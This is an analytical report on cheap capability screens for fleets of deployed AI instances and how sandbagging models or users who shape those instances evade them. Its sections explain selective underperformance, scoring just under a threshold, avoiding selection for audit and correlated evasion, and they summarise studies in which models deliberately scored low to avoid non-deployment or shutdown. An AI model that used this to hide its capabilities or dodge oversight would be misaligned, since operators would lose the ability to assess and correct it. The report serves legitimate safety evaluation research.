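# Evasion of cheap capability screens by adapted AI models and their users

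## Screening every AI instance cheaply and testing a few in full

A capability screen is a short, cheap test that the operator of an AI system gives to many deployed copies of a model to decide which need a longer, more expensive assessment. It looks for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks or give real help with a biological weapon. Developers usually test the base model for these abilities before release, but the copies start to differ once customers add memories, instructions, tools and further training. Few operators could afford to test every copy thoroughly, so they can instead screen every copy and fully test only those that the screen flags. This arrangement handles honest errors well, but it works much less well when a copy, or the user behind it, has a reason to pass the screen.

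An *instance* here is one deployed copy of a model together with its own memory, instructions, tools or fine-tuned weights. Weights are the numbers set during training, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset. An *adapted instance* is one that has changed since the developer tested the base model.

### How one base model becomes many instances

Much of an AI instance's adaptation happens outside its weights. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers on agents that alter themselves as they work. These agents can change their model parameters, memory entries, tool definitions, skill libraries and workflows. An assistant that stores a user's corrections is an adapted instance in this sense, and so is a coding agent that turns a successful run into a reusable procedure. Chen, Feng and colleagues argue that information that was harmless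 when the agent first encountered it can influence a later decision in a different setting, so measuring an agent only once isn't enough.

Customers can also change a model's weights by fine-tuning it. A policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offer customers fine-tuning or have announced plans to. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and no longer admits new users, according to the *Supervised fine-tuning* page of its developer documentation.

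An AI agent's ability can change substantially while its model's weights stay fixed. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) froze Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and let three methods rewrite its harness, which consists of the system prompt, memory, skills and controlling code. With a method that rewrites a section of strategy advice in the prompt, the agent started at 53.8% accuracy on tool-use tasks in which it had to ask the user for missing details, and gained 15.5 percentage points after 50 training tasks of that kind. It then lost 13.0 of those points after working through 50 tasks in which the user supplied every detail and needless questions counted against it. Most effects in the study were smaller (averaged over four sequences of tasks, the best method ended 3.7 points above its starting level), and the tasks were harmless office and science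 exercises. Even so, a score taken at the start would have been well below this agent's accuracy after the first 50 tasks, and a new score taken then would have been too high after 50 more.

An agent's safety behaviour also drifts when its memory contains only harmless tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, without changing their weights. For the web experiments, they gave each agent a memory of workflows drawn from 812 ordinary tasks on shopping sites, forums and similar sites, and showed it the three most relevant entries at each step. They then gave it harmful requests from separate benchmarks and measured how often it carried them out. On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50%. The rate for Claude Sonnet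 4.5, the most cautious of the seven on this benchmark, rose from 17% to 23%. In a simulated household, where the agents practised on 269 benign chores before receiving 269 hazardous instructions, GPT-4o's rate rose from 21.2% to 29.0%. The rate rose in all 21 pairings of model and benchmark.

Models often do worse with longer inputs, so the memories might have done damage by their length alone. To check this, Zhao and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment, in which the memory grows as the agent works, and compared the memories with padding of the same length in the system instructions. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful BrowserART tasks with its memories, 38% with the padding and 37% with neither, so the content of the memories seems to matter. Zhao and colleagues plausibly suggest that because the memories record completed tasks, an agent that keeps consulting them leans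 towards acting where it should refuse. When they also stored examples of refusal, the rate of harmful actions rose less, but the agent completed fewer of its harmless tasks.

BrowserART is small, and Claude's shift on it amounts to six tasks, which could partly be noise. The shift went in the same direction in every comparison, which is better evidence than any one figure. A more serious limit here is that the experiment measured willingness, so a model that starts doing a harmful task it used to decline counts as changed even if it could always do the task. The Gemini study measured ability, but on harmless tasks. Neither experiment followed a dangerous capability as it appeared in a deployed instance, so the case for retesting depends on combining their results.

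### The two-phase design and where it comes from

In the first phase, the operator gives every instance the same screen, a short set of questions or tasks that yields a score, and flags each instance whose score crosses a threshold. In the second phase, the operator gives the flagged instances the full test, which has longer tasks, closer grading and elicitation (prompting, training or other work meant to bring out a model's real ability). A flagged instance that turns out harmless goes back to work, and the operator restricts, rolls back or shuts down one that turns out to have the capability. Instances that the screen does not flag, the *passed instances*, carry on without further examination. The operator must repeat the whole cycle at intervals because instances keep changing.

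Survey statisticians developed the method of screening everyone and fully testing only a few long before there were AI systems to test. *Two-phase epidemiological surveys in psychiatric research* (Dunn, Pickles and colleagues, 1999) traces the design to a 1938 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman and its first psychiatric use to the 1960s. Like full tests of AI systems, diagnostic interviews by clinicians take too much time and money to give to everyone in a general population, where most people are well. Researchers therefore give everyone a short questionnaire and choose whom to interview partly by the answers. The General Health Questionnaire, which appeared around 1970, made the method popular.

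A later example, the Tianjin Mental Health Survey of 2011–12, is close in size to the fleet in the worked example below. It supplied the data for *Help-seeking behaviors among Chinese people with mental disorders*. Researchers screened 11,748 adults with an expanded version of that questionnaire. They selected everyone at high risk, 45.7% of those at moderate risk and 11.5% of those at low risk for a full interview, and 4,438 people took part. Under the basic design described above, they would have interviewed no one at low risk.

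The analogy is a good one, but an epidemiologist wants to know how common a disorder is, while an operator wants to find the particular instances that have the capability. The epidemiologist can adjust the estimate for missed cases. Instances that the operator misses stay in service, even if a similar adjustment shows roughly how many there are.

### A fleet of 10,000 instances

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 instances, and 100 of them, the *capable instances*, have the dangerous capability. The *prevalence* of the capability is then 1%. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of capable instances that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of the other instances that it doesn't flag. In this example, the screen has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and we assume for now that the full test makes no errors.

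| | Capable | Not capable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the screen | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Passed by the screen | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The screen correctly flags 90 of the 100 capable instances and mistakenly flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. So 85% of the flags are false alarms, despite the screen's 95% specificity, because harmless instances outnumber capable ones by 99 to 1. The operator can tolerate these false alarms because the full test clears them. Among the instances that pass the screen, about one in 940 is capable, compared with one in 100 before screening.

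The operator has run 585 full tests instead of 10,000, but must also pay for the screens. If *c* is the cost of one screen as a fraction of the cost of a full test, and *f* is the share of instances flagged, the operator saves a fraction 1 − *c* − *f* of the cost of testing every instance in full. Assuming, for illustration, that a screen costs a hundredth as much as a full test, the 10,000 screens cost as much as 100 full tests. The total cost is then equal to that of 685 full tests, a saving of about 93%. This saving leaves 10 capable instances in service.

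### Verification bias

We know about those 10 misses only because the example stipulates them. A real operator who fully tests only the flagged instances finds 90 capable ones and has no record of any miss. If the operator calculates the screen's sensitivity from the fully tested instances, the result is 90 out of 90, or 100%. Statisticians call this *verification bias*. It arises when a test's result influences which cases get the definitive check, and the analyst treats the checked cases as representative of all cases.

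Suppose a second fleet, also of 10,000, has 200 capable instances, and the screen catches only 45% of them, with specificity still at 95%. The screen flags 90 capable instances and 490 harmless ones, so full testing confirms 90 of 580, compared with 90 of 585 in the first fleet. Nobody could tell the two fleets apart from those figures, but in the second the screen has missed 110 capable instances. A simple count of confirmed cases would also put prevalence at 0.9% in both fleets, when it is really 1% in the first and 2% in the second. *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies* (Alonzo and Pepe, 2003) describes the same problem in medical surveys.

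Checking a sample of the cases that pass a screen removes the bias only if the analyst corrects for the sampling. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) works through a study of 1,000 people, 100 of them ill, using a test with a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%. Researchers verify everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative. They find 80 ill people among the positives and 2 among the negatives they checked, so the naive sensitivity is 80 out of 82, or 98%. The naive specificity falls to 47% because most of the healthy people who tested negative are left out of the count. To correct the sensitivity, the analyst multiplies the 2 ill people found in a tenth of the negatives by ten. That gives an estimated 20 ill people among all the negatives and a sensitivity of 80 out of 100, or 80%.

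In Alonzo's starker medical example, doctors gave 487 patients with chest pain a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart under strain. They then used angiography to check for coronary disease in 62.5% of those who tested positive and 6.9% of those who tested negative. The ultrasound's estimated sensitivity was 74.1% based only on the patients who had angiography, and 24.0% after correcting for how they were selected. The corrected figure is tentative because it relies on only 28 negatives who had angiography. It also assumes that, among patients with the same ultrasound result, the doctors' choice of whom to send for angiography was unrelated to who was ill, which is a strong assumption in an emergency department.

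Psychiatric surveys provide a cleaner example, because the researchers draw the second-phase sample at random. In a survey in Verona that Dunn and colleagues reanalysed, 1,558 people filled in a questionnaire and 250 of them were interviewed. Of the 60 interviewed from the lowest-scoring group, 27 had a disorder. Each of the 60 represented about 17 people, so on the survey's own weights more than half of all cases were in the lowest-scoring group. With a cut-off between scores of 6 and 7, the questionnaire had a specificity of 0.96 and a sensitivity of 0.18. The cut-off was arbitrary, and Dunn and colleagues say it is not a useful one, but it shows that a test can raise few false alarms and still miss about four in five cases. Only interviews with low scorers would have revealed this. Dunn and colleagues therefore criticise survey designs that skip the lowest scorers and count them as healthy,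 unless outside evidence supports doing so. The equivalent for a fleet of AI instances is to give the full test to some of the instances that pass the screen as well.

### What a low miss rate costs

An operator worried about misses might lower the threshold so that the screen flags more instances and misses fewer capable ones. The number of extra full tests this requires depends on how well the screen separates capable instances from the rest, and small, fast AI classifiers sometimes separate two groups badly. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (Li, 2026) tested two such models, LAYA and JEV, as gates in front of a large language model. In one trial, the gate judged whether a retrieved passage was relevant to a question, and the large model would run only if the gate judged it relevant. With the threshold set so that the gate wrongly dropped no more than 5% of the relevant cases, 92.4% of the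 calls to the large model still went ahead with LAYA and 79.8% with JEV.

These percentages do not carry over directly to the fleet, because about 42% of Li's cases were relevant. Even a perfect gate could have avoided no more than 58% of the calls, whereas a perfect screen of the fleet would avoid 99% of the full tests. The false-alarm rate does carry over. By Li's figures, JEV let through roughly 69% of the irrelevant passages in order to keep 95% of the relevant ones. A screen that separated capable from incapable instances no better than that would flag about 6,900 of the 10,000 instances. It would catch 95 capable instances, compared with 90 for the baseline screen, but the operator would have to run nearly twelve times as many full tests.

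In Li's other trial, JEV screened requests to an AI system and sent only the doubtful ones to a language model for safety review. At one setting, 65.6% of requests went on to the reviewer. An early version of the analysis put the saving at 23.9% of the cost of review, but it left out the cost of running the pre-screen, which was about a fifth of the price of a review for each request. With that included, the saving was 4.3%. At a more cautious setting, the two steps together cost 4.7% more than sending every request to the reviewer. Review in this trial cost only $72 per million requests. Full capability tests cost far more, so in a fleet of AI instances the screen's price should matter less and the share of instances flagged should matter more.

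Dunn and colleagues reached a similar view about surveys. They judged that using two phases often gains little. The gain grows as the disorder gets rarer, and is likely to vanish once the screen costs more than half as much as the interview. They measured the gain by the precision of the estimated prevalence, not the number of cases found, but both conditions favour two phases in the baseline fleet, where the capability is rare and the screen is cheap.

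The 90% sensitivity figure depends on a threshold, which someone has to choose using examples whose true status they know. Li chose thresholds on one half of the data, aiming to miss 5% of positives, and then applied them to the other half. The miss rate exceeded 5% about half the time. On tasks with only 100 to 200 positive examples, it reached at least 10% to 17%, depending on the task, in the worst 5% of trials. An operator with a hundred known capable instances for calibration would face much the same uncertainty, so a sensitivity of 90% is best read as the middle of a fairly wide range.

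### Present practice, and the assumption underneath

No company appears to have published a deployment that screens every AI instance for capability and fully tests the flagged ones. The closest published examples are checks on fine-tuned models. When a customer's fine-tuning job finishes, OpenAI assesses the new model in 13 categories of harmful content, such as threats, propaganda and advice on illicit acts, and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar procedure for its Azure cloud service, in which Microsoft automatically checks the training data, simulates a conversation with the finished model, and records only whether the model is deployable. Both companies run this first phase on every fine-tuned model, but neither describes a second phase in which a more thorough test settles doubtful cases.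 Both look for harmful content rather than dangerous capabilities, and because they check at the end of training, they don't cover what an instance stores in memory afterwards.

The 10,000-instance example therefore uses invented inputs to model how such a system would behave. Its assumption that the screen's errors are accidental matters more than the choice of numbers. In the example, a capable instance has a 10% chance of getting past because the questions happen to miss what it can do, much as an ultrasound can miss a narrowed artery. The patient can't influence the ultrasound image. People filling in a psychiatric questionnaire can play down their symptoms, but epidemiologists can usually assume that few people have much to gain by doing so. The correction for verification bias relies on a similar assumption, that among cases with the same test result, those selected for checking are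 as likely to be ill as the rest.

The screen's 90% sensitivity holds only if neither the instance nor its user can choose which side of the threshold the score falls on. That assumption is much less safe for AI instances. An instance may score below its real ability on purpose (*sandbagging*), or a user may adapt it so that it passes the screen and keeps the capability (*shaping*).

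## How the design fails when the screen score can be chosen

Suppose that 60 of the 100 capable instances in the same fleet of 10,000 are now certain to evade the screen. The arithmetic is the same whether they are sandbagging, were shaped by users, or are a mix of both. The other 40 capable instances behave as before, so the screen flags 36 and misses 4. The harmless instances have no reason to change, so the screen still flags 495 of them by mistake.

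| | Capable, evading | Capable, not evading | Not capable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the screen | 0 | 36 | 495 | 531 |
| Passed by the screen | 60 | 4 | 9,405 | 9,469 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The screen passes 64 capable instances, compared with 10 in the original fleet. Its *effective sensitivity*, the share of all capable instances it flags once some of them evade, has fallen from 90% to 36%. About one in 148 passed instances is now capable, up from one in 940.

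The operator sees only that the screen flagged 531 instances and that the full test confirmed 36 of them. An operator who still believes that the screen catches 90% of capable instances will divide 36 by 0.9 and conclude that the fleet contains 40, of which 4 remain in service. The same calculation gave 100 for the original fleet, so successful evasion looks to the operator like a 60% fall in the number of dangerous instances. The operator also saves money by running 54 fewer full tests.

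### A formula for effective sensitivity

Let *s* be the screen's sensitivity to capable instances that don't evade, *e* the share of capable instances that try to evade, and *q* the probability that an attempt succeeds. If a failed attempt leaves the instance with the ordinary chance of being flagged, then

effective sensitivity = *s*(1 − *eq*).

In the evaded fleet, this is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6 × 1), or 36%. If only half the attempts succeeded, it would be 63%. The assumption about failed attempts may favor the evaders too much, because a clumsy attempt could produce an oddly low score and attract attention.

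A better screen helps little. Raising *s* from 90% to 99% would lift effective sensitivity in the evaded fleet from 36% to 39.6%, and even a perfect screen would reach only 40%. The formula also shows why the operator's estimate was exactly 40. In a fleet with *N* capable instances, the screen catches *Ns*(1 − *eq*) of them. The operator divides that count by *s* to get the estimate, which leaves *N*(1 − *eq*), the number of capable instances minus the successful evaders.

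The 60% evading share is invented, like the other inputs to the example. No published measurement of this share from a deployed fleet appears to exist, and the operator in the example couldn't measure it either, partly because adapted models and their users can choose the screen score.

### The tested party sets the sensitivity

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) studied a general version of this problem in *Strategic Classification*. They start from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents would soon buy books that nobody read. They model this as a game in which one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the other may then alter what the rule measures, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the second player and rejection −1, so that player will accept any cost below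 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

The designer can often anticipate faked scores. If faking gets harder the more applicants inflate their scores, the designer can raise the passing score by as much as they can manage to inflate them. Hardt and colleagues tried this approach on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. A spammer can freely change a message's length but loses money by removing the link it was written to spread, so they treated length as ten times easier to change than links. Their classifier beat a standard one when spammers did even a little gaming, and it did so even when the assumed difficulty of each change was substantially wrong.

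A capability screen gives the operator much less information. Someone who can't solve a problem will struggle to fake a high score, but someone who can solve it can easily get it wrong. A capable instance also loses almost nothing by scoring low, because it doesn't need a good result on the screen for anything else. In Hardt and colleagues' model, if every contestant can reach a passing result without losing more than passing is worth to them, any published rule that passes some inputs will pass everyone who wants to pass. The operator can then only flag every instance or flag none, so no threshold separates the capable instances from the rest.

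In practice, a user has to spend time shaping an instance to evade the screen and may damage the capability in the process. A model has to recognise the screen and produce plausible errors. These difficulties can keep *e* and *q* below 1, but they depend on the evaders' skill and motives, and the operator can't look them up in the screen's specification.

### Calibration on instances with nothing to hide

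The 90% figure comes from instances already known to be capable. If testers made those instances for the purpose, or found them by ordinary testing, the instances had no particular reason to hide what they could do. The calibration therefore measures *s* and provides no information about *e* or *q*. Using a thousand calibration instances instead of a hundred would only make the estimate of *s* more precise.

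Thresholds often transfer badly even when nobody is trying to beat them. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews software that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. In a South African comparison of 12 commercial products, sensitivity ranged from below 50% to 89.1% at the same cut-off score of 0.5. When one manufacturer updated its product, the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61, and keeping the old threshold cut specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%. Recalibration restored the product's sensitivity to 90%. This was possible because researchers could obtain new X-rays from people whose true condition they had established, and because the patients had not altered their X-rays in response to the old threshold.

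The operator of an evaded fleet has no comparable supply of new cases. *The Strategic Perceptron* (2020) analyses a classifier that learns from a stream of people who adjust to its current rule, so all of its data comes from manipulated cases. Standard learning algorithms can then cycle and make mistakes without limit, even if a perfect classifier exists. The fleet's data is also limited because the only capable instances it identifies are the 36 that didn't evade. Retraining the screen on those would make it better at catching the kind of instance it already catches.

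Testers can instead build evading instances themselves and see how many get through, as a team from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic did in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). This estimates *q* for the kinds of evasion the testers thought of. It can't show what share of a real fleet is evading.

### Evasion that also defeats the full test

The analysis so far has assumed that the full test makes no errors. In the basic two-phase design, the test's accuracy hardly matters to an evader, because an evader passes the screen and never takes the full test. But it matters a great deal once an operator checks some of the instances that passed the screen by giving them the full test.

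Assuming that the two phases err independently would be a mistake. If a screen missed 10% of capable instances and a full test missed 5%, and the errors were unrelated, only one capable instance in 200 would get past both. In medical testing, errors are often related. *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases* (Keter, Vanobberghen and colleagues, 2024) models a tuberculosis survey in which a radiologist and a computer read the same chest X-rays, and laboratories ran two tests on the same sputum. Both laboratory tests are liable to miss a patient with few bacteria. The model includes this dependence because tests that rely on similar biological mechanisms tend to fail on the same people.

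The screen and the full test both infer an AI instance's ability largely from its behaviour, so an instance that underperforms whenever a task resembles a test of dangerous capability may underperform on either. If all 60 evaders in the example could hide their ability on both, giving the full test to the entire fleet would find only 40 of the 100 capable instances.

A longer test may not solve this. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers models that behave exactly like a safe model except on inputs that are rare in testing and common in use. If a fraction ε of test items are such inputs, the chance that *m* randomly drawn items include at least one is 1 − (1 − ε)^*m*. Suppose one item in 10,000 would expose the hidden behaviour. A 100-item screen then has about a 1% chance of including one, and a 2,000-item full test about 18%. A tester would need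 roughly 30,000 items for a 95% chance.

Testers who choose each question based on earlier answers can often do better than those who draw questions at random, but Srivastava proves that they have limits too. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who deploys a model can hold private information that triggers behaviour no efficient tester could find without it. These are worst-case results about testers who see only a model's outputs, and they don't show how many real models behave this way. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) similarly concludes, though without theorems, that if a model can infer it is being evaluated, good behaviour during the evaluation can't rule out different behaviour in deployment.

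The full test also includes elicitation, and the design depends heavily on whether that can bring out what an evader is hiding.

### What the fleet's records leave undetermined

The standard correction for verification bias, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983, might seem to offer a way out. It is the calculation behind the medical examples above, and Alonzo derives it from Bayes' rule. In terms of the fleet, the analyst estimates two numbers:

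- *A*, the capable instances among those flagged: the number flagged, multiplied by the capable share of the flagged instances that had the full test.
- *B*, the capable instances among those passed: the number passed, multiplied by the capable share of the passed instances that had the full test.

The corrected sensitivity is *A*/(*A* + *B*). In the evaded fleet, *A* is 531 × 36/531, or 36. If no passed instance has had the full test, *B* is 9,469 × 0/0, which is undefined. An operator who sets *B* to zero gets the naive figure of 100% again.

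Alonzo describes a method by Andrzej Kosinski and Huiman Barnhart for finding every sensitivity consistent with a set of incomplete results. In the fleet, any number of the 9,469 passed instances could be capable, from none to all, so the method gives a range of 0.4% to 100%. Both the true sensitivity of 36% and the assumed 90% are consistent with the records.

Outside information can narrow this range. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, mention a Bayesian method for studies in which nobody who tests negative gets the definitive test. The method needs prior information to estimate the prevalence of the disease. An operator with independent grounds for expecting 100 capable instances would notice that 36 was far too few. But in a fleet that keeps adapting, the operator is still trying to find out how many instances are capable.

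Tuberculosis researchers face the same gap in their data, and their results depend on how they fill it. Chen, Pan and colleagues report that the estimated prevalence in a Lesotho survey ranged from 0.83% to 2.72% according to how analysts treated people who had not had the definitive test. In simulations by Keter and colleagues, counting untested people as healthy worked acceptably as long as overall prevalence was below 3%. The fleet's prevalence is 1%, but this result does not justify counting every passed instance as harmless. Keter and colleagues assumed a prevalence of only 0.1% among people who showed no sign of disease and were therefore ineligible for the laboratory tests. That assumption may be fair for tuberculosis, but in the evaded fleet 0.7% of passed instances are capable, and they make up nearly two-thirds of all capable instances.

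Giving the full test to some passed instances supplies the missing term. Suppose that the operator fully tests a random tenth of them and that the full test sees through evasion. The sample of 947 would contain about 6.4 capable instances on average. Multiplying by ten gives 64, and the corrected sensitivity is 36/(36 + 64), the right answer. (Any one sample could stray a fair way from it, which is a matter of sample size.)

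If the evaders also beat the full test, the same procedure makes the screen look more sensitive than it is. The sample can reveal only the 4 capable instances that the screen missed by accident. On average it would find 0.4 of them, which scales up to 4 and gives a corrected sensitivity of 36/40, or 90%. This would appear to confirm the operator's original assumption. About two samples in three would contain none of the 4, and the corrected sensitivity would then be 100%.

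*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) shows how much a test's corrected sensitivity can depend on a few cases. In its example, 500 patients have a scan, and 40 of the 400 with normal results also have a biopsy. If 5 of those 40 turn out to have cancer, the scan's corrected sensitivity is 57%. With 2 it is 77%, with 1 it is 87%, and with none it is 100%. The paper also discusses a published study of a cervical cancer test that had no false negatives and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one false negative would have reduced that figure to 70%. If evaders can also beat the full test, it will miss the cases on which the correction relies.

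### When an evader can influence who is checked

The correction also assumes that, among instances with the same screen result, capable ones are as likely as others to get a full test (statisticians call this *missing at random*). Choosing passed instances by lottery meets this requirement. An operator may prefer to choose those that look suspicious, perhaps because of complaints, unusual activity or a recent change of tools. When the screen's errors are accidental, this may find more capable instances than a lottery would. But a user who wants to avoid attention can keep a shaped instance's activity ordinary and so influence whether it gets a full test.

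Suppose the operator's method selects 10% of ordinary passed instances but only 2% of the evaders, because they have made themselves look unremarkable. The full test, again assumed to be accurate, finds on average 1.2 of the 60 evaders and 0.4 of the other 4 missed instances. The correction scales these up to an estimate of about 16 missed instances, when there are 64, and puts the screen's sensitivity at 69%. Testing more instances in these proportions would not remove the error.

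Statisticians can adjust for such selection if they know how much more likely an ill person is to be checked than a healthy person with the same test result. Arifin and Yusof note that this ratio is usually unknown and hard to estimate, so analysts try a range of values and report the resulting limits. In a hospital, the ratio reflects doctors' habits, which are fairly stable. In a capability screen, the evader helps set the ratio and has an incentive to push it outside the range the analyst considers plausible.

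### Two kinds of evader

The arithmetic is the same for a sandbagging model and a user who shapes an instance, but the two differ in ways that affect which defences might work. In a third, intermediate case, a user tells the model to underperform and the model complies.

| | Model that sandbags unprompted | User who shapes an instance | Model that follows a user's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it knows | What it can infer from its training and its current context | Published rules, and which of the user's instances have passed | The user knows the purpose, and the model may know only the instruction |
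| What it controls | Its own answers and actions | Memory, instructions, tools and sometimes training data | The user controls the instruction and the model carries it out |
| What it gains | Perhaps continued operation without restriction or retraining | Use of the capability | The user gains, and the model needs no aim of its own |
| Can a sanction reach it? | The operator can retrain or remove it, with uncertain deterrent effect | Yes, if the operator can identify the user | It can reach the user, while retraining may stop the compliance |

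A user with several instances can learn over time by seeing which ones stay in service and adjusting the rest, whereas a model that meets the screen in a single session may have little more to go on than the wording of the questions. The user is also closer to the strategic party in Hardt and colleagues' game, who weighs a benefit against a cost. A ban, a forfeited payment or a prosecution adds to that cost, provided that the user can't simply return under another name. How much follow-up is needed to deter such a user is a question for game theory.

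It is much less clear what would count as a sanction for a model. The operator can delete an instance, but deletion deters only if the prospect of it changes what the instance does beforehand, and that prospect may lead the instance to underperform. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models underperformed after prompts led them to expect unlearning or shutdown if they did well, and argues that such behaviour can arise without any training in deception. An operator would also use unlearning or shutdown on an instance that fails the full test. A harsher response to capability could therefore give a model more reason to hide it, unless the model also had reason to expect that hiding would fail.

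In the mixed case, the user wants a particular screen score and instructs the model, which is able to produce it. This requires less skill from the user than shaping the score through training, and it doesn't require the model to have any preference about its own future. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarises earlier findings as showing that either a model or its handlers can shape an evaluation score. An operator who finds such a case has to deal with both the user and the model, because the model will do the same for the next user if only the first is banned, and the user may turn to another method if only the model is retrained. The instruction may at least remain in the instance's prompt or memory, where the operator can read it more easily than they could interpret a change to the weights.

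Hidden underperformance can also arise without anyone intending it. Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability may only suppress it, and that training a model not to refuse may teach it to underperform quietly instead. No sanction applies in these cases because nobody is evading the screen, but the screen still becomes less sensitive.

### Instances that fail together

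The formula uses an average success rate, which doesn't show how the successes are distributed. In a fleet built on one base model, they could be highly concentrated. Many instances may also share an *adapter*, a small set of extra trained weights that changes how the base model behaves. If an adapter lets one instance pass the screen while keeping the capability, it will probably do the same for the others that use it.

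Suppose the 60 evaders each have a 50% chance of success. If their chances are independent, about 30 will get through, nearly always between 20 and 40, and effective sensitivity will stay close to 63%. If all 60 depend on the same adapter, either all of them get through or none does. The average is still 63%, but the operator's actual sensitivity is 36% if the adapter works and 90% if it doesn't.

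Research on forecasting gives an idea of how alike the copies of a model can be. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had groups of language-model agents bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. The errors of agents running the same model had a correlation of about 0.7, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated and 1 that they always coincided. To express what this does to a group, they used the formula

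effective number = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ),

where *N* is the number of agents and ρ the correlation between their errors. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more barely helps: when they ran markets with 5 to 40 agents, the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5. If the 60 evaders' successes had the same correlation, they would amount to about 1.4 independent attempts. The standard deviation of the number that get through would rise from about 4 to about 25.

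The correlation was measured on mistakes in two-option questions, mostly with small models, so evasion could be either more or less uniform than that. In one family of models, a common method of training towards preferred answers raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80, so a shared training stage can make copies more alike. Giving ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Instances with different instructions may therefore differ somewhat in whether they pass a screen, but an operator shouldn't count them as independent.

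Using several base models would only partly help. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 between different model families, lower than within a family. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance, and warns against using the number of providers as a measure of diversity.

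Shared origins can also help the operator. If a full test exposes one evader, the operator has good reason to test every instance with the same adapter and could find all 60. But ten instances with the same adapter that pass both the screen and the full test provide little more reassurance than one, because whatever allowed the first to pass may have worked for the other nine.

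## Evidence that models and users can hold down a test score

In the formula for effective sensitivity, *e* is the share of capable instances that try to evade the screen, and *q* is the share of attempts that succeed. Most experiments provide evidence about *q*, because researchers usually give a model some reason to do badly and then see whether it can. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between what an AI system can do when instructed and its *propensity* to do the same thing unasked. A model that fails a test on request has shown that it can hold its score down. It is harder to establish whether the model would have done so unasked, so it helps to sort the evidence by what caused the low score.

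### Models told to underperform

Summerfield and colleagues credit a 2024 study by van der Weij and colleagues with coining the term sandbagging. The study used the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation, to tell a model to answer wrongly where a right answer might give away something dangerous. The model got questions wrong that it readily answered correctly under control instructions. According to the summary in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, its general performance held up, so the drop was confined to the dangerous subjects.

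This selectivity would help an instance blend into the fleet of 10,000. An instance that answers ordinary questions well and fails only those about pathogens would look like a competent assistant that doesn't know much about pathogens, as would most of the 9,900 harmless instances. If it did badly at everything, it would be of little use to anyone and might look broken.

Models can also aim for a particular score. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers measured each model's normal accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, then asked it to reach a stated level of accuracy and compared the two scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to sandbagging, and several closed-source models sandbagged markedly. A model that can hit a target can score just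 below a screen's threshold, where its result looks like an honest one. MMLU tests general knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show that models can control their scores as well on long practical tasks.

Small models can underperform much more crudely. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* reports that Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, answered largely by position when told to underperform on multiple-choice questions, choosing option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. A model can lower its score this way without knowing which answers are right. Together with the MMLU result, this suggests that precise underperformance takes some ability. If so, the most capable instances in a fleet may also be the best at evading screens.

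### Models told only what a high score would lead to

Meinke and colleagues, also in 2024, tested a model without telling it to answer wrongly. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the prompt gave the model the goal of advancing research in mathematics and said it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. The model scored lower than it did without that statement, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Meinke and colleagues also reported some form of scheming in five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The developers have since superseded all five.

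Summerfield and colleagues call the added information a secondary instruction. That term is a little strong, since nobody told the model to fail. But the prompt gave it a goal and a reason why a high score would thwart that goal, so the model needed little further reasoning to underperform on purpose.

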